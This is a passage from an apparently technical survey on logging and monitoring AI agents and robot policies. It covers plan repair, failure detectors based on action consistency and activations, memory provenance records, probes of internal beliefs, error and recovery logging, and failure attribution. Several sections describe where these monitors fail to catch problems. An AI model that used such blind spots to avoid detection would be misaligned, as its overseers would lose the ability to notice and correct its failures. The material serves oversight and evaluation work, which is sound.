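**A threshold for repair.** Under these assumptions, repair is better than replanning up to a single threshold depth of damage and worse beyond it. If even a fresh plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair shallow damage and abandon the goal after deep damage. Tewari's illustrative settings use a 30-step plan in which success is worth 40 and replanning subtracts 3. With no penalty for changing steps, the threshold is about 32% of the plan. A penalty of 0.25 per changed step raises it to about 65%, and from about 0.67 upwards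 repair is better at every depth. An agent that seems to stick stubbornly to its plan may therefore be responding to a penalty its designers set.

**Dependencies.** If one randomly chosen step breaks, the expected number of steps to recheck is

1 + R/n

where n is the number of remaining steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. When the kitchen robot's four steps form a chain, R is 6 and the result is 2.5. Two separate chains of two steps give 1.5, and four independent steps give 1. A chain therefore reaches the threshold for replanning after less initial damage.

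The empty shelf shows a limit of this measure. The missing cup breaks "grasp", and every later step depends on it, so the effective depth is 100%. But one added step repairs the whole plan. Tewari acknowledges that depth is only an upper bound when a substitute can achieve the same effect as the broken step. The record should therefore note any available substitute, or an analyst may wrongly conclude that the robot should have replanned.

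**The price of keeping a worse plan.** A repaired plan that is worse overall than a fresh one is still worth keeping if the stability price is at least

σ* = (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (D_P − D_R)

Suppose the repair takes the kitchen robot 30 seconds longer than the fresh plan, counting both planning and execution. The distances are 1 and 3, so σ* is 30 / 2, or 15 seconds per changed step. If the resident is out of the room, a changed step probably doesn't affect them, so the robot should use the fresh plan. If a second robot has scheduled its work around the first, the repair may be better.

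Therefore, as the effort of planning approaches zero and changes carry no penalty, the threshold also falls towards zero, and the best policy is to replan after almost every disturbance. The exception is minor damage that the agent can repair without effort. Frequent revisions by a language model agent may be reasonable when planning is this easy, even if they annoy the people who have to follow the plan.

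**Repeated disruptions.** When every revision has some minimum cost, an agent should tolerate a small mismatch between its plan and the situation. It should revise once the mismatch passes a limit, provided that the cost of the mismatch grows at least as fast as the cost of repair. Tewari also assumes that each repair adds "patch debt", which raises the cost of running the plan until the agent builds a fresh one. If that debt can outgrow the extra cost of replanning, a run of repairs should end in a fresh plan; otherwise, patching forever may be optimal. The assumption fails when a repair also simplifies the plan, but the number of repairs since the last fresh plan is easy to record.

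Measuring how deep the damage to a plan goes is useful only if the answer could change the agent's decision. If the damage is predictably deep and a new plan is worth more than giving up, the agent should replan without measuring first. An agent that revised its plan without investigating was therefore not necessarily careless, but the record should show whether it checked.

Tewari tested the results numerically and found no violations in 1.6 million evaluations of the basic model. This is good evidence that the mathematics follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real agents. The theory has not been tested on deployed agents. It agrees only qualitatively with the findings of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues, with no parameters fitted to their data.

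The theory is more useful for choosing what to record than for grading an agent's decisions. A harness can log failed preconditions, dependencies, the computation used for planning, and plan distance. Measuring the quality lost through repair requires occasional trials in which the planner both repairs and replans after the same disruption. The people who run the system must decide how much weight to give plan stability, and they should write it down before anyone uses it to judge an agent too reluctant to change its plan.

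### Action chunks as short plans

A robot policy also makes plans, but over much shorter periods. If it predicts an action chunk of H movements and the robot carries out the first R, the remaining H − R movements are a plan for the next moments. The policy then observes the scene again and predicts a new chunk that covers those same moments. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between the two predictions as a warning of failure in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

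Their action chunk consistency score compares the predicted positions of the gripper:

score = (1/D) Σ_d [ (1/(H − R)) Σ_i |old_(R+i),d − new_i,d| / v_d ]

Here *i* counts the overlapping movements and *d* counts the D dimensions of position, normally three. The divisor v_d is the distance between the highest and lowest new positions in the overlap, and represents speed. Dividing by it makes an error of a given size raise the score more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. A minimum value for v_d prevents very large scores when the robot is almost still. The table works through two cases in one dimension.

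| | Arm speeds up | Arm reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction | 10, 12, 14 | 10, 12, 14 |
| New prediction | 10, 13, 17 | 10, 7, 4 |
| Differences | 0, 1, 3 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Average difference | 1.33 | 5 |
| Range of new prediction | 7 | 6 |
| Score | 0.19 | 0.83 |

A high score means greater inconsistency. A single reversal can be a sensible correction, so the detector smooths the score over time:

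smoothed score = α × previous smoothed score + (1 − α) × new score

With α at 0.9, a smoothed score of 0.19 followed by a new score of 0.83 rises only to 0.25. It would take seven such reversals in a row to pass 0.5. The paper's main text gives α as 0.9, but an appendix gives 0.1 and describes lower values as stronger smoothing, apparently reversing the roles of the two weights. Using 0.1 in the formula above would raise the score to 0.77 in one step. Storing the unsmoothed scores and the exact formula avoids this confusion.

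The recorder has to save each complete prediction before the software discards it. The score depends on the part of the old chunk that the robot never carried out, so an analyst can't compute it from the commands that reached the motors. For chunks of 50 movements with seven 8-byte values each, predicted ten times a second, this adds about 0.1 GB an hour to the 0.6 GB of joint data.

The record also needs the number of movements carried out from each chunk, so that analysts can align old and new predictions for the same moments. Suppose both predictions are 10, 12, 14, so their score is 0. An analyst who misaligns them by one movement compares 12, 14 with 10, 12. The average difference and the range are then both 2, so a perfectly consistent policy scores 1.

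A policy can also fail while its predictions stay consistent, for example by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Seligmann and colleagues therefore add a second detector, which measures how far the policy's activations just before its last layer lie from those the fine-tuning data produced. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each value normally varies and how the values vary together. For example, if a single activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 9 is two standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 4.

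The detector calculates a squared distance for each position in the chunk and keeps the largest. Because these policies start each prediction from random noise, the detector uses the same noise sample every time, so changes in the activations reflect the scene. Either detector raises an alarm when its score passes its threshold. The activation detector needs the data used to fine-tune the policy but no examples of failure, unlike detectors trained on activations from both successful and failed runs.

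The tests covered two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks and a large set of simulated ones. Blocks and Stack T required precision, Kitchen and Drawer had several stages, Cups had demonstrations that solved the task in different ways, and Mixer depended on the instruction. Each policy ran about 80 times per real task.

They compared their detectors with three baselines. ACE samples many possible chunks and measures how much they vary, STAC compares whole distributions of overlapping chunks, and Diff computes a form of the policy's training error on the policy's own predictions. With 32 samples each, all three were too slow to run live, so the researchers applied them to recorded runs.

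The next table shows the results for π0.5 on the real tasks. The measure combines precision (the share of alarms that marked real failures) and recall (the share of failures that raised an alarm) across all possible thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of runs that failed. Because that share varies by task, scores can only be compared fairly within a row.

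| Task | Best baseline | Chunk consistency | Activation distance | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Chunk consistency worked well on Blocks and Kitchen, where failing robots tended to make rapid, jerky movements, but poorly on Drawer and Cups. Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. The figures give limited support for this claim, since consistency alone averages 0.83 and the combination 0.77, and on X-VLA the two are about equal, at 0.95 and 0.94.

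Adding the second detector helps more when the thresholds are fixed, as they would be in use. The researchers set them from 20 successful runs per task. For X-VLA on Drawer, consistency alone caught 40% of failures and the combination caught 96%, although about one in nine of the combination's alarms was false. For π0.5 on Stack T, the share of failures caught rose from 35% to 66% with no false alarms. On Mixer, it rose only from 17% to 33%, even though consistency had scored 0.85 there across all thresholds. With so few calibration runs, one unusual success can push a threshold too high, so an operator should save the calibration runs along with the alarms.

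Running both detectors added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. They can still miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its movements may be smooth and its activations ordinary. They could miss the kitchen robot's wiping, for example, if the policy had learned it from demonstrations. Even the dropped cup might not raise the consistency score, which tracks the gripper's position but not how far its fingers are open.

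## Recording memory use and internal activations

"Memory activation" in an AI agent can mean two things. It can mean that the harness fetches a stored item, such as a note about where a cup is, and adds it to the model's context, which is the text the model receives for one call. It can also mean that the activations inside the network change as the model processes that text. Fetched items are readable and take little space to log, while activations take far more space and require extra software to interpret. An investigator may need both, because a note can reach the model without affecting its plan, and the model can act on a belief that isn't in any note.

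### The fields for stored memory

The kitchen robot went to the empty shelf because of a memory lookup. The table gives a full record of that lookup and of later changes to the memory store, assuming the store also held a newer note about the cup.

| Field | Value | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "red cup location" | Reveals a badly worded search |
| Items returned, with scores | Note 12, "red cup on shelf", 0.91; note 40, "cup left by sink", 0.84 | Identifies the notes that competed |
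| Items placed in context | Note 12, full text | Establishes what the planner received |
| Source | Robot's camera, with a pointer to each image | Separates an observation from a guess or a visitor's remark |
| Age | Note 12, nine days; note 40, two hours | Reveals that the older note won |
| Writes | Note 41, "red cup in dishwasher", 14:03:50 | Predicts what later errands will find |
| Edits and deletions | Note 12 deleted at 14:03:51, old text kept | Preserves the evidence |
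| Context rewrites | None | Identifies text that left the prompt |

In this version, the search ranked notes by wording and ignored their age. Other faults would have sent the robot to the same shelf. If note 40 had not existed, the fault would have been the robot's failure to write down something it detected two hours earlier. If the harness had placed both notes in the context, the planner would have chosen the wrong one. The deletion also matters because a copy of the store made the next day would contain no record of the shelf.

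A record needs separate fields for the memory items returned and the items placed in context, because a harness may drop some results or cut one short to save space. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) presents MemUse, a framework that follows each memory item after it reaches an agent. Its recorder copies every request sent to the model, marks the parts that came from memory, and notes whether each item arrived in full, in part or in an unknown state. If a stored note ends with a warning, the note is poor evidence that the model received the warning, because the harness may have cut off the last line. Some systems insert the same items before every call, and a recorder can store that text once, as with tool definitions.

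*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) defines a memory item's source and age by its origin (a scan, an inference, a document, a dialogue or manual entry), a creation time that never changes, and a pointer to the evidence behind it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds the period for which an item is valid, any conflict with other items, and its later influence. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) points out that stores keeping only plain text tend to lose this information.

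A nine-day-old note about the position of the sink is probably still correct, so age alone doesn't show that a note is wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which new evidence invalidates something an agent had stored. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in users' questions, and they struggled to recognise that one change should invalidate related memories. If the resident moved all the crockery to a new cupboard, for example, the note about the red cup would be wrong even though nobody mentioned the cup.

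One remedy is to store what each conclusion depends on. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that an agent using these stored dependencies was nearly as safe as one that checked everything, and made 37% fewer checks in the main setting. The method works only to the extent that the agent records its reasons when it writes the note.

Summaries cause a different kind of loss. Suppose the robot finds the shelf empty, and the harness later shortens that part of the conversation to "searched for cup". The planner might then send the robot back to the shelf. The record should hold the full text before and after each rewrite, the time of the rewrite, and the version of the model that wrote the summary. An analyst can then list the facts that disappeared and rerun the next call with the original text to check whether the loss changed the plan.

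### Whether the agent used an item

A model may ignore a note placed in its context, or may already have the same information from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues measured how often agents use what they receive by applying MemUse to 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent, covering 500 software tasks and three memory systems in four configurations. A second language model read the runs and judged each item's relevance, accuracy, novelty, influence on the agent's actions, and effect. An action that merely matched general advice, such as "run the tests", did not count as use, because a coding agent would probably run the tests anyway.

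Most items were irrelevant, and between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones went unused, depending on the system. Of the 714 items the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and 64 made no difference, while the judge could not determine the effect of the other 213. In just over half of the 714 cases, the agent first acted on the item at a later step than the one at which it arrived, so an analyst who checks only the agent's next action would miss those cases.

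Task success and the accuracy of a memory item are poor substitutes for tracing how the agent used the item. The share of tasks solved with memory stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the share solved without it, and 89 of the 383 runs with helpful memory still failed. Ten items that contradicted the evidence still helped, for instance because testing a suggested fix exposed the real cause of a bug. Only 3 of the 16 harmful items contradicted the evidence.

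These figures depend on a language model's judgement of recorded runs. They cover what the agent did after receiving an item, but not what it would have done without it.

### Rerunning the step without the item

Rerunning the model call without a memory item directly tests whether that item affected the output. *ConMem* (2026) uses this design for chat responses, keeping the model configuration the same and changing only whether the model can access the memory. A single pair of runs is weak evidence because a model's output can vary between runs even with the same memory.

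Suppose an analyst reruns the kitchen robot's first planning call 30 times with the shelf note and 30 times without it. The plan starts at the shelf in 27 runs with the note and in 6 without it, perhaps because cups are often on shelves. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52 to 88, so the note clearly affected the plan. If the counts were 18 and 15, the difference would be 10 points and the interval would run from about −15 to 35, which is compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests memory in robot policies, also notes that a non-significant difference doesn't show that an effect is negligible. To show that an effect is negligible, the analyst must choose the largest effect that would be unimportant and check that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

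Duplicates can also hide an effect. If another note says "cups are kept on the shelf", deleting note 12 may change nothing, although the planner relied on the information in both notes, so the analyst should also delete them together. *ReplayLens* (2026) describes a method called CAMEO that compares an item on its own with the same item among the rest of the store. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) avoided the problem by erasing every mention of one technique, shattering rocks to make building blocks, from an agent's memory files. Over five one-hour runs, the agent's average number of towers fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. This is good evidence that the erased mentions supported tower building specifically.

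Replacing an item, unlike deleting it, tests whether the planner follows the item's content. If the analyst changes "shelf" to "counter" in a note and the new plan starts at the counter, the planner is following what the note says. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) reports replacements of this kind in a test with six possible actions. When the field that determined the right action came from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 96% of cases and Qwen3-max in 53%. A simple check that the field belonged to the current event cut both rates to 3%. The harness can make that check only if each item has an event identifier.

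### Memory inside a robot policy

Some robot policies store their memory as numbers instead of sentences. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) tested whether one such policy, Mem-0, uses this memory correctly. In one simulated task, a robot picks up a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. By then the possible trays are empty, so the current image doesn't show where the block came from. The researchers built pairs of histories that ended in the same present situation, then gave the policy the memory from each history in turn, with the same random seed.

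The movements changed in all 64 pairs. The policy chose the correct tray 73% of the time, but only 20 pairs were correct in both directions under all three random seeds. In a second task, swapping the memory changed the movements in all 24 pairs but never changed the chosen tray. A change in the robot's movement therefore shows that the memory had some effect, but not necessarily on the decision.

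Tests on a physical robot were harder to interpret. A different random seed changed the joint angles by 0.067 radians on average, while a different memory changed them by only 0.008. Physical repeats with the same starting movements did not reproduce the robot's direction, but offline reruns reproduced the saved actions exactly. For a policy with memory, the record therefore needs the full input, the random seed and a snapshot of the memory at each important decision. Mem-0's memory holds 126,976 bytes, so even one snapshot a second would take less than 0.5 GB an hour.

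### What a log of retrievals cannot determine

Rerunning is slow, but an ordinary log of which items the agent retrieved and whether it succeeded cannot always replace it. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that when every search returns the same number of items, the value of each memory cannot be determined from such a log, however many runs it contains.

Suppose the robot always retrieves two notes and succeeds in 70% of its errands. Without notes, it might succeed in 50%, with each note adding 10 percentage points, or in 30%, with each note adding 20. Both explanations predict 70% with any two notes, so more errands with two notes can't show which is right. Errands with one note could, because the first explanation predicts 60% and the second predicts 50%.

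Behnam found no determined values in any of 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks. Sharing one memory store across questions, varying the number of items retrieved and sometimes retrieving rarely used ones raised the determined share from 0.1% to 79.7% on one set of questions. These changes lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on that set but raised it by 2.7 points on another. A system that reports a "usefulness score" for each memory should therefore also store how often it retrieved each item and each pair of items, because those counts are enough to check whether the data support the scores.

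### Reading beliefs with probes

Activations can contain information that appears in neither the notes nor the output. The usual tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To build one for the kitchen robot, an engineer would collect activations from many planning calls, label each with the cup location given in that call's input, and train the classifier to predict the label. The engineer would then test the probe on calls not used in training.

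*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to test whether an agent's bad moves came from wrong beliefs. The agent, built on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and had to walk to a goal square. For each square, a probe predicted whether the network represented it as a wall, open space, the agent or the goal, and these predictions together formed a decoded map.

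The probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. A linear probe reached 39% on grids where the main probe reached 76%, so a weak probe can miss information that is present. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true ones, even on the largest grids. A separate probe predicted the next move in 42% of cases before the model wrote its reasoning and in 66% afterwards. Accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60% over the same period. A recorder that saves activations only right before the action would therefore capture the next move better but lose part of the map.

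The researchers then compared each move with the best moves on the true map and on the decoded one. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Likewise, walking to an empty shelf would be a sensible move for the kitchen robot if its planner believed the cup was there.

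The 57.9% figure probably overstates how many errors false beliefs explain. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some bad moves would look correct by chance on even a random map. The agent's moves also matched the true map more often than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%). Wrong beliefs about position don't explain every error, since the agent collected a useless key in 17% of runs where the grid contained one.

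The probes also show only a correlation. To test for cause, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect on the agent's choice, so a property can be easy to read in a layer that doesn't affect the choice on its own. The choice changed only when they altered all layers at once, at particular positions in the text.

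### Predicting robot failure from activations

A probe can also predict whether a robot is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the last layer of a robot policy and updates a failure score as the robot works. Unlike the activation detector in VLA-FAIL, it learns from failed as well as successful runs. These runs come from several tasks and are labelled only by their final outcome.

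The studies measure accuracy with ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across four simulated settings, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78 on tasks absent from its training data, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It added less than a millisecond to each prediction. In one run on a real robot, the alarm went off after an object slipped out of the gripper.

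SAFE sets its alarm threshold from successful runs, using a method that limits false alarms to a chosen rate if new runs resemble the old ones. The limit isn't guaranteed on unseen tasks, where an operator would most want it, because those runs may not resemble the old ones.

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) combined activations with records of movement. They collected 1,400 simulated runs in which something had changed, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction. Their predictor used the type of change, 14 measures of the commands so far, and an average of the activations from the tenth action onwards. They held out each of ten tasks in turn and trained on the other nine. The table gives the results after 60 actions.

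| Predictor | ROC-AUC on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | 0.850 |
| VLA-Scope without movement data | 0.834 |
| VLA-Scope without activations | 0.791 |
| ActProbe, which uses movement and the instruction | 0.813 |
| SAFE, retrained on the same runs | 0.806 |

Activations improve the prediction, but much of the accuracy is possible with only the commands that a good record already contains. The unseen tasks were also fairly similar to the others, since all ten tasks came from one family in one simulator.

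The number of false alarms depends on how the operator uses the score. At the sixtieth action, 71% of the runs that would fail and 13% of those that would succeed were above the alarm threshold. By then, 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes had crossed it at least once, so an operator who stops the robot at the first alarm would interrupt about half of the successful runs. The record should include the score at every step and the alarm rule, because "alarm" could mean either that the score is above the threshold now or that it has crossed it at some point.

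### How much activation data to keep

A typical mid-sized language model has 32 layers, and each passes on 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). At 2 bytes per number, that comes to

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB a token

An agent run of 100,000 tokens therefore produces about 26 GB, roughly 65,000 times the size of the text. That figure excludes the intermediate numbers computed within each layer. The table compares options that take less storage for the same run, assuming it contains 500 actions.

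| What the recorder stores | Size | What a later analyst can't do |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers, every token | 26 GB | Examine calculations within a layer |
| One layer, every token | 0.8 GB | Compare layers, or read a property found only in another layer |
| One layer, last token before each action | 4 MB | Follow how a belief changed during the reasoning |
| One probe's score, every token | 0.4 MB | Ask a new question, or check whether the probe misread the activations |
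| Exact tokens and model version only | 0.4 MB | Recover any activations if the model is no longer available |

Recomputing activations later is attractive for anyone who has the model's weights. The analyst feeds the recorded tokens back through the same model and recomputes whichever layers are needed. Sampling adds no randomness because the text is already fixed, but different hardware or software may produce slightly different numbers. For a robot policy, the analyst also needs the original images and any random noise used in the prediction, so heavily compressed video may not be good enough.

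Storing only a probe's score is the riskiest way to save storage. A failure score might stay low throughout the unexplained wiping, since the robot completed its errand. Months later, an investigator might want to train a new probe to test whether the policy registered a wet surface when the wiping began. They could do that with a layer's stored activations, but not with the failure scores alone. A sensible compromise is to keep the score throughout, one layer's activations before each action, and all layers' activations for a short period around alarms and unexplained changes of task.

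VLA-Scope needs only one vector of 4,096 numbers per action. At ten actions a second and 2 bytes per number, this comes to about 0.3 GB an hour, half the volume of the kitchen robot's joint data. Storing only the running average would take less space, but an analyst could not tell when a brief change occurred.

All these choices depend on access to the model. Companies that offer a model only through an online service generally don't release its activations, so customers can record the text but can't train probes. Even with full access, a probe may stop working after a model update, because the new network can represent the same property with different numbers. The old probe will still produce a score, without any error message. Zhu and colleagues kept the policy fixed, so their accuracy figures don't cover this case. SAFE also reports that it is unclear how well its detector transfers to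 a different robot body or from simulation to reality. The engineer should therefore store the model and probe versions with every score, keep a set of labelled test inputs, and rerun the probe on them after each update before anyone relies on its scores again.

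## Recording errors and repairs

A failure score can signal that a run is going badly, but someone reading the record later needs to know what went wrong, when it started and whether the system fixed it. Each error therefore needs its own entry. The entry covers an error episode, the part of a run from when an error starts until it is repaired or abandoned.

### Four times for each error

Suppose the cup slips out of the kitchen robot's gripper on the way to the dishwasher during a later errand. The table gives the times in seconds from the start of the "carry the cup" sub-task.

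| Time | Seconds | Event | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 12.0 | Fingers close as the cup slides out | Afterwards, from joint data |
| Detection | 14.5 | Routine camera check finds the gripper empty | Live |
| First corrective action | 15.0 | Arm turns back towards the cup | Live, if the software links the action to the error |
| Resolution | 21.0 | Gripper holds the cup again | Live if something checks the grip, otherwise afterwards |

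The robot took 2.5 seconds to detect the slip and another 6.5 seconds to repair it. More frequent camera checks would speed up detection, and a better grasp would speed up the repair.

The software can't log the onset live, because if it had registered the slip at 12.0 seconds, that would also be the time of detection. An analyst has to find the onset afterward, and how accurately they can place it depends on the sampling rate. A recorder that stores movement once every two seconds, the default in the ethical black box draft, could place this onset up to two seconds late, shrinking the apparent delay from 2.5 seconds to as little as 0.5.

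Abandonment is also hard to log because agents often give up on a problem without saying so. If the robot starts wiping the counter and never returns to the cup, the analyst needs a rule for deciding that it gave up, such as "no corrective action before the end of the run", and should store the rule with the label.

Observers can disagree even about when an error began. The cup slipped at 12.0 seconds, but the planner may have set too light a grip long before that. The visible error and its suspected cause are best stored as separate, linked entries, so that the measured times stay the same if someone later revises the cause.

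### Errors that never reach the log

Suppose the robot makes 20 errors in a month, detects 16 and repairs 12 of those. It detects 80% of its errors, repairs 75% of the ones it detects, and repairs 60% overall. The robot's own log contains only the 16 detected errors, so a manager who reads it will conclude that the repair rate is 75%.

A worse detector can make the logged repair rate look better. If the robot detected only the 10 most obvious of its 20 errors and repaired 9 of them, the logged repair rate would be 90%, although the robot had repaired only 45% of its errors. The average time to detection has the same flaw because it leaves out undetected errors.

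To estimate how many errors the log is missing, a reviewer can search the video and joint data without looking at the log. Suppose the log lists 16 errors, and the reviewer finds 10, 8 of which are also in the log. If the system and the reviewer detect errors independently, the log contains about 80% of all errors, so the total is about 16 / 0.8 = 20. This method tends to underestimate the total because both are more likely to find obvious errors. The reviewer should also include runs with no logged errors, because the system may have failed to notice errors in them.

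### Kinds of response

A repair rate doesn't show how the system responds when something fails. The table separates six responses to the slip.

| Response | Example in the kitchen | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Identical retry | Same grasp, same grip force | Same tool and arguments |
| Changed retry | Same grasp, firmer grip | Same tool, different arguments |
| Different method | Push the cup against the wall, then lift it | Different tool, same step of the plan |
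| New plan | Fetch a tray to carry the cup | New plan version, with its plan distance |
| Request for help | Ask the resident to pick up the cup | Message to a person, and the wait for a reply |
| Carrying on unaware | Drive to the dishwasher with an empty gripper | Next planned step, with no detection logged |

The last row needs careful interpretation, because an agent may notice a problem and sensibly ignore it. Unless the software would have logged a detection, the absence of one is not good evidence that the agent was unaware of the problem.

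Simple rules can sort many responses to errors automatically. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on installing research software, classifies what an agent does after a failed command. "Inspect" means reading logs or files, "adapt" means changing something before trying again, and "loop" means failing repeatedly with at most two distinct commands. Exact retries are grouped under "other" with anything that fits no category, so readers can't tell from the summary alone how often they occur. Because an agent may spend time inspecting logs or files between detecting an error and correcting it, the record should include when that diagnosis starts, so that it isn't mistaken for delay.

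Retrying was by far the most common response to a first failed tool call in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026). Agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of runs, depending on the model, and stopped at once in fewer than 12%. The retry figures combine the first two rows of the table, so they don't separate repeats of a malformed call from attempts with corrected arguments, which are much more likely to succeed.

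Sometimes the harness, rather than the model, handles a failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several mechanisms for this, including a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times and a function in OpenAI's toolkit, which the developer can change, that converts a tool failure into a message for the model. A recorder that keeps only the final result would show three attempts as one slow success. Each attempt therefore needs its own span, with a field for what started it, and the record should hold both the original error and the version the model received.

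### Silent errors

In a silent error, nothing in the system signals a failure. The tool may report success when its action failed, or the agent may misread a correct result. The planner also received no error signal when the grasp returned "object held" just before the cup fell.

Some evidence suggests that silent errors cause a large share of failed runs. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) labelled the critical failure in each of 170 failed software agent runs from four sources. Misreading a tool's output accounted for 21% to 34% of these failures, depending on the source. Invalid calls, system failures and blocked actions, which usually produce an error message, together accounted for 3% to 23%. The labels exclude errors that an agent recovered from, so errors with messages may make up a larger share of all errors. Still, a team that counted only failed calls would miss most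 of the critical failures in these runs.

Detecting silent errors requires a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account. One agent in the study looked up a shop's products and reported 11 available T-shirt options. A rule that recounted the options in the stored tool response exposed the mistake, which was possible only because the full response had been stored. When the tool response itself is wrong, as with the grasp, the check needs a separate observation, such as a camera image or the finger positions.

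Monitors can also look for signs of trouble in the pattern of a run while it is in progress. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored a range of these early warnings by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores about 0.5. The best reached 0.82 on coding runs but only 0.65 on tool-use runs from the benchmark τ-bench. Information about how steps depended on each other seemed to improve detection on finished coding runs by 0.147, but the gain disappeared when the analysis adjusted for run length more flexibly. A team testing its own monitor should therefore first check whether it does better than counting steps.

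### Benchmarks of recovery

Researchers usually measure recovery by making a tool fail on purpose, so they know exactly when the failure began. The result depends on the kind of failure they inject. An agent that retries everything will look robust if the fault disappears on the next call, while an agent that responds sensibly may still fail if the fault is permanent. *Bench2Robust* (2026) therefore fixes in advance whether a retry can work, the agent must switch to another tool, or no path remains. Stopping to report the problem is a good response when no path remains but a poor one when a retry can work. A record of a real failure should also state which case applied, which an engineer can sometimes determine by testing the tool again afterwards.

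The main difficulty may be working out what has failed. *Beyond Function Calling* compared two ways of helping agents that had failed a task: telling them what was wrong with the tools, or giving them 10 more rounds without a hint. It concludes that most failures without a hint were on tasks the agent could have completed if it had identified the problem.

Advice on how to recover from errors has had mixed results. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) injected tool errors while agents worked on files and issues in an isolated copy of GitLab, a platform for software projects. A run succeeded only if it reached the right final state and included the required reads, checks and final response. The main experiment, with 1,944 planned runs, compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder. Advice lowered the success rate by 8.33 percentage points in one result, left it unchanged in another and raised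 it by 1.06 points in a third. The last two results are inconclusive because some outcomes were missing.

A revised recovery policy did better on six related tasks. With guidance, 161 of 192 planned runs ended in the correct state and one outcome was unknown, compared with 142 of 192 with neutral feedback. The gain is 9.90 percentage points if the unknown run counts as a failure and 10.42 if it counts as a success. Reporting both figures is an honest way to handle gaps in any record, and here the missing outcome hardly changes the result. The benefit also depends on the model. GPT-4o mini improved in these later experiments, while the two stronger models already completed the recoverable cases. Gupta collected no human validation.

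Instructions can change how an agent recovers from errors, which is another reason to record the prompt in use. *When Tools Fail* (2026) varies the prompt, with one version that gives ordinary instructions and another that warns of tool failures and describes ways to recover.

The choice of measure can completely hide poor recovery. Some benchmarks restart an agent several times from a saved point, compare possible next actions, and check whether separate sets of runs agree on the best one. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why agreement is not enough. Suppose two actions succeed 90% and 80% of the time at one saved point, and 20% and 10% at another. With one trial of each action, the better action wins outright with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 at the first point and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 at the second. The paper proves that the two probabilities match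 for any number of trials. A record of winners can't distinguish an agent that usually recovers from one that rarely does, so it should also include the number of successes.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, the failure may become visible many steps after the mistake that caused it. Researchers call the search for that mistake failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem and introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

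Under one definition, a mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is chosen. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total applying this definition to logs of failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step. It identified the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. Judging one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but accuracy was 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Accuracy on both tasks fell as the logs grew longer.

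Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first builds a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and uses a language model to choose the decisive step. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking at step 12, a second agent left out a film when it compared rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the wrong total. The graph connects the three steps, and the retrieved table includes the omitted film, so the mistake lies at step 16.

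| Runs | Method, using the model GLM-5.2 | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
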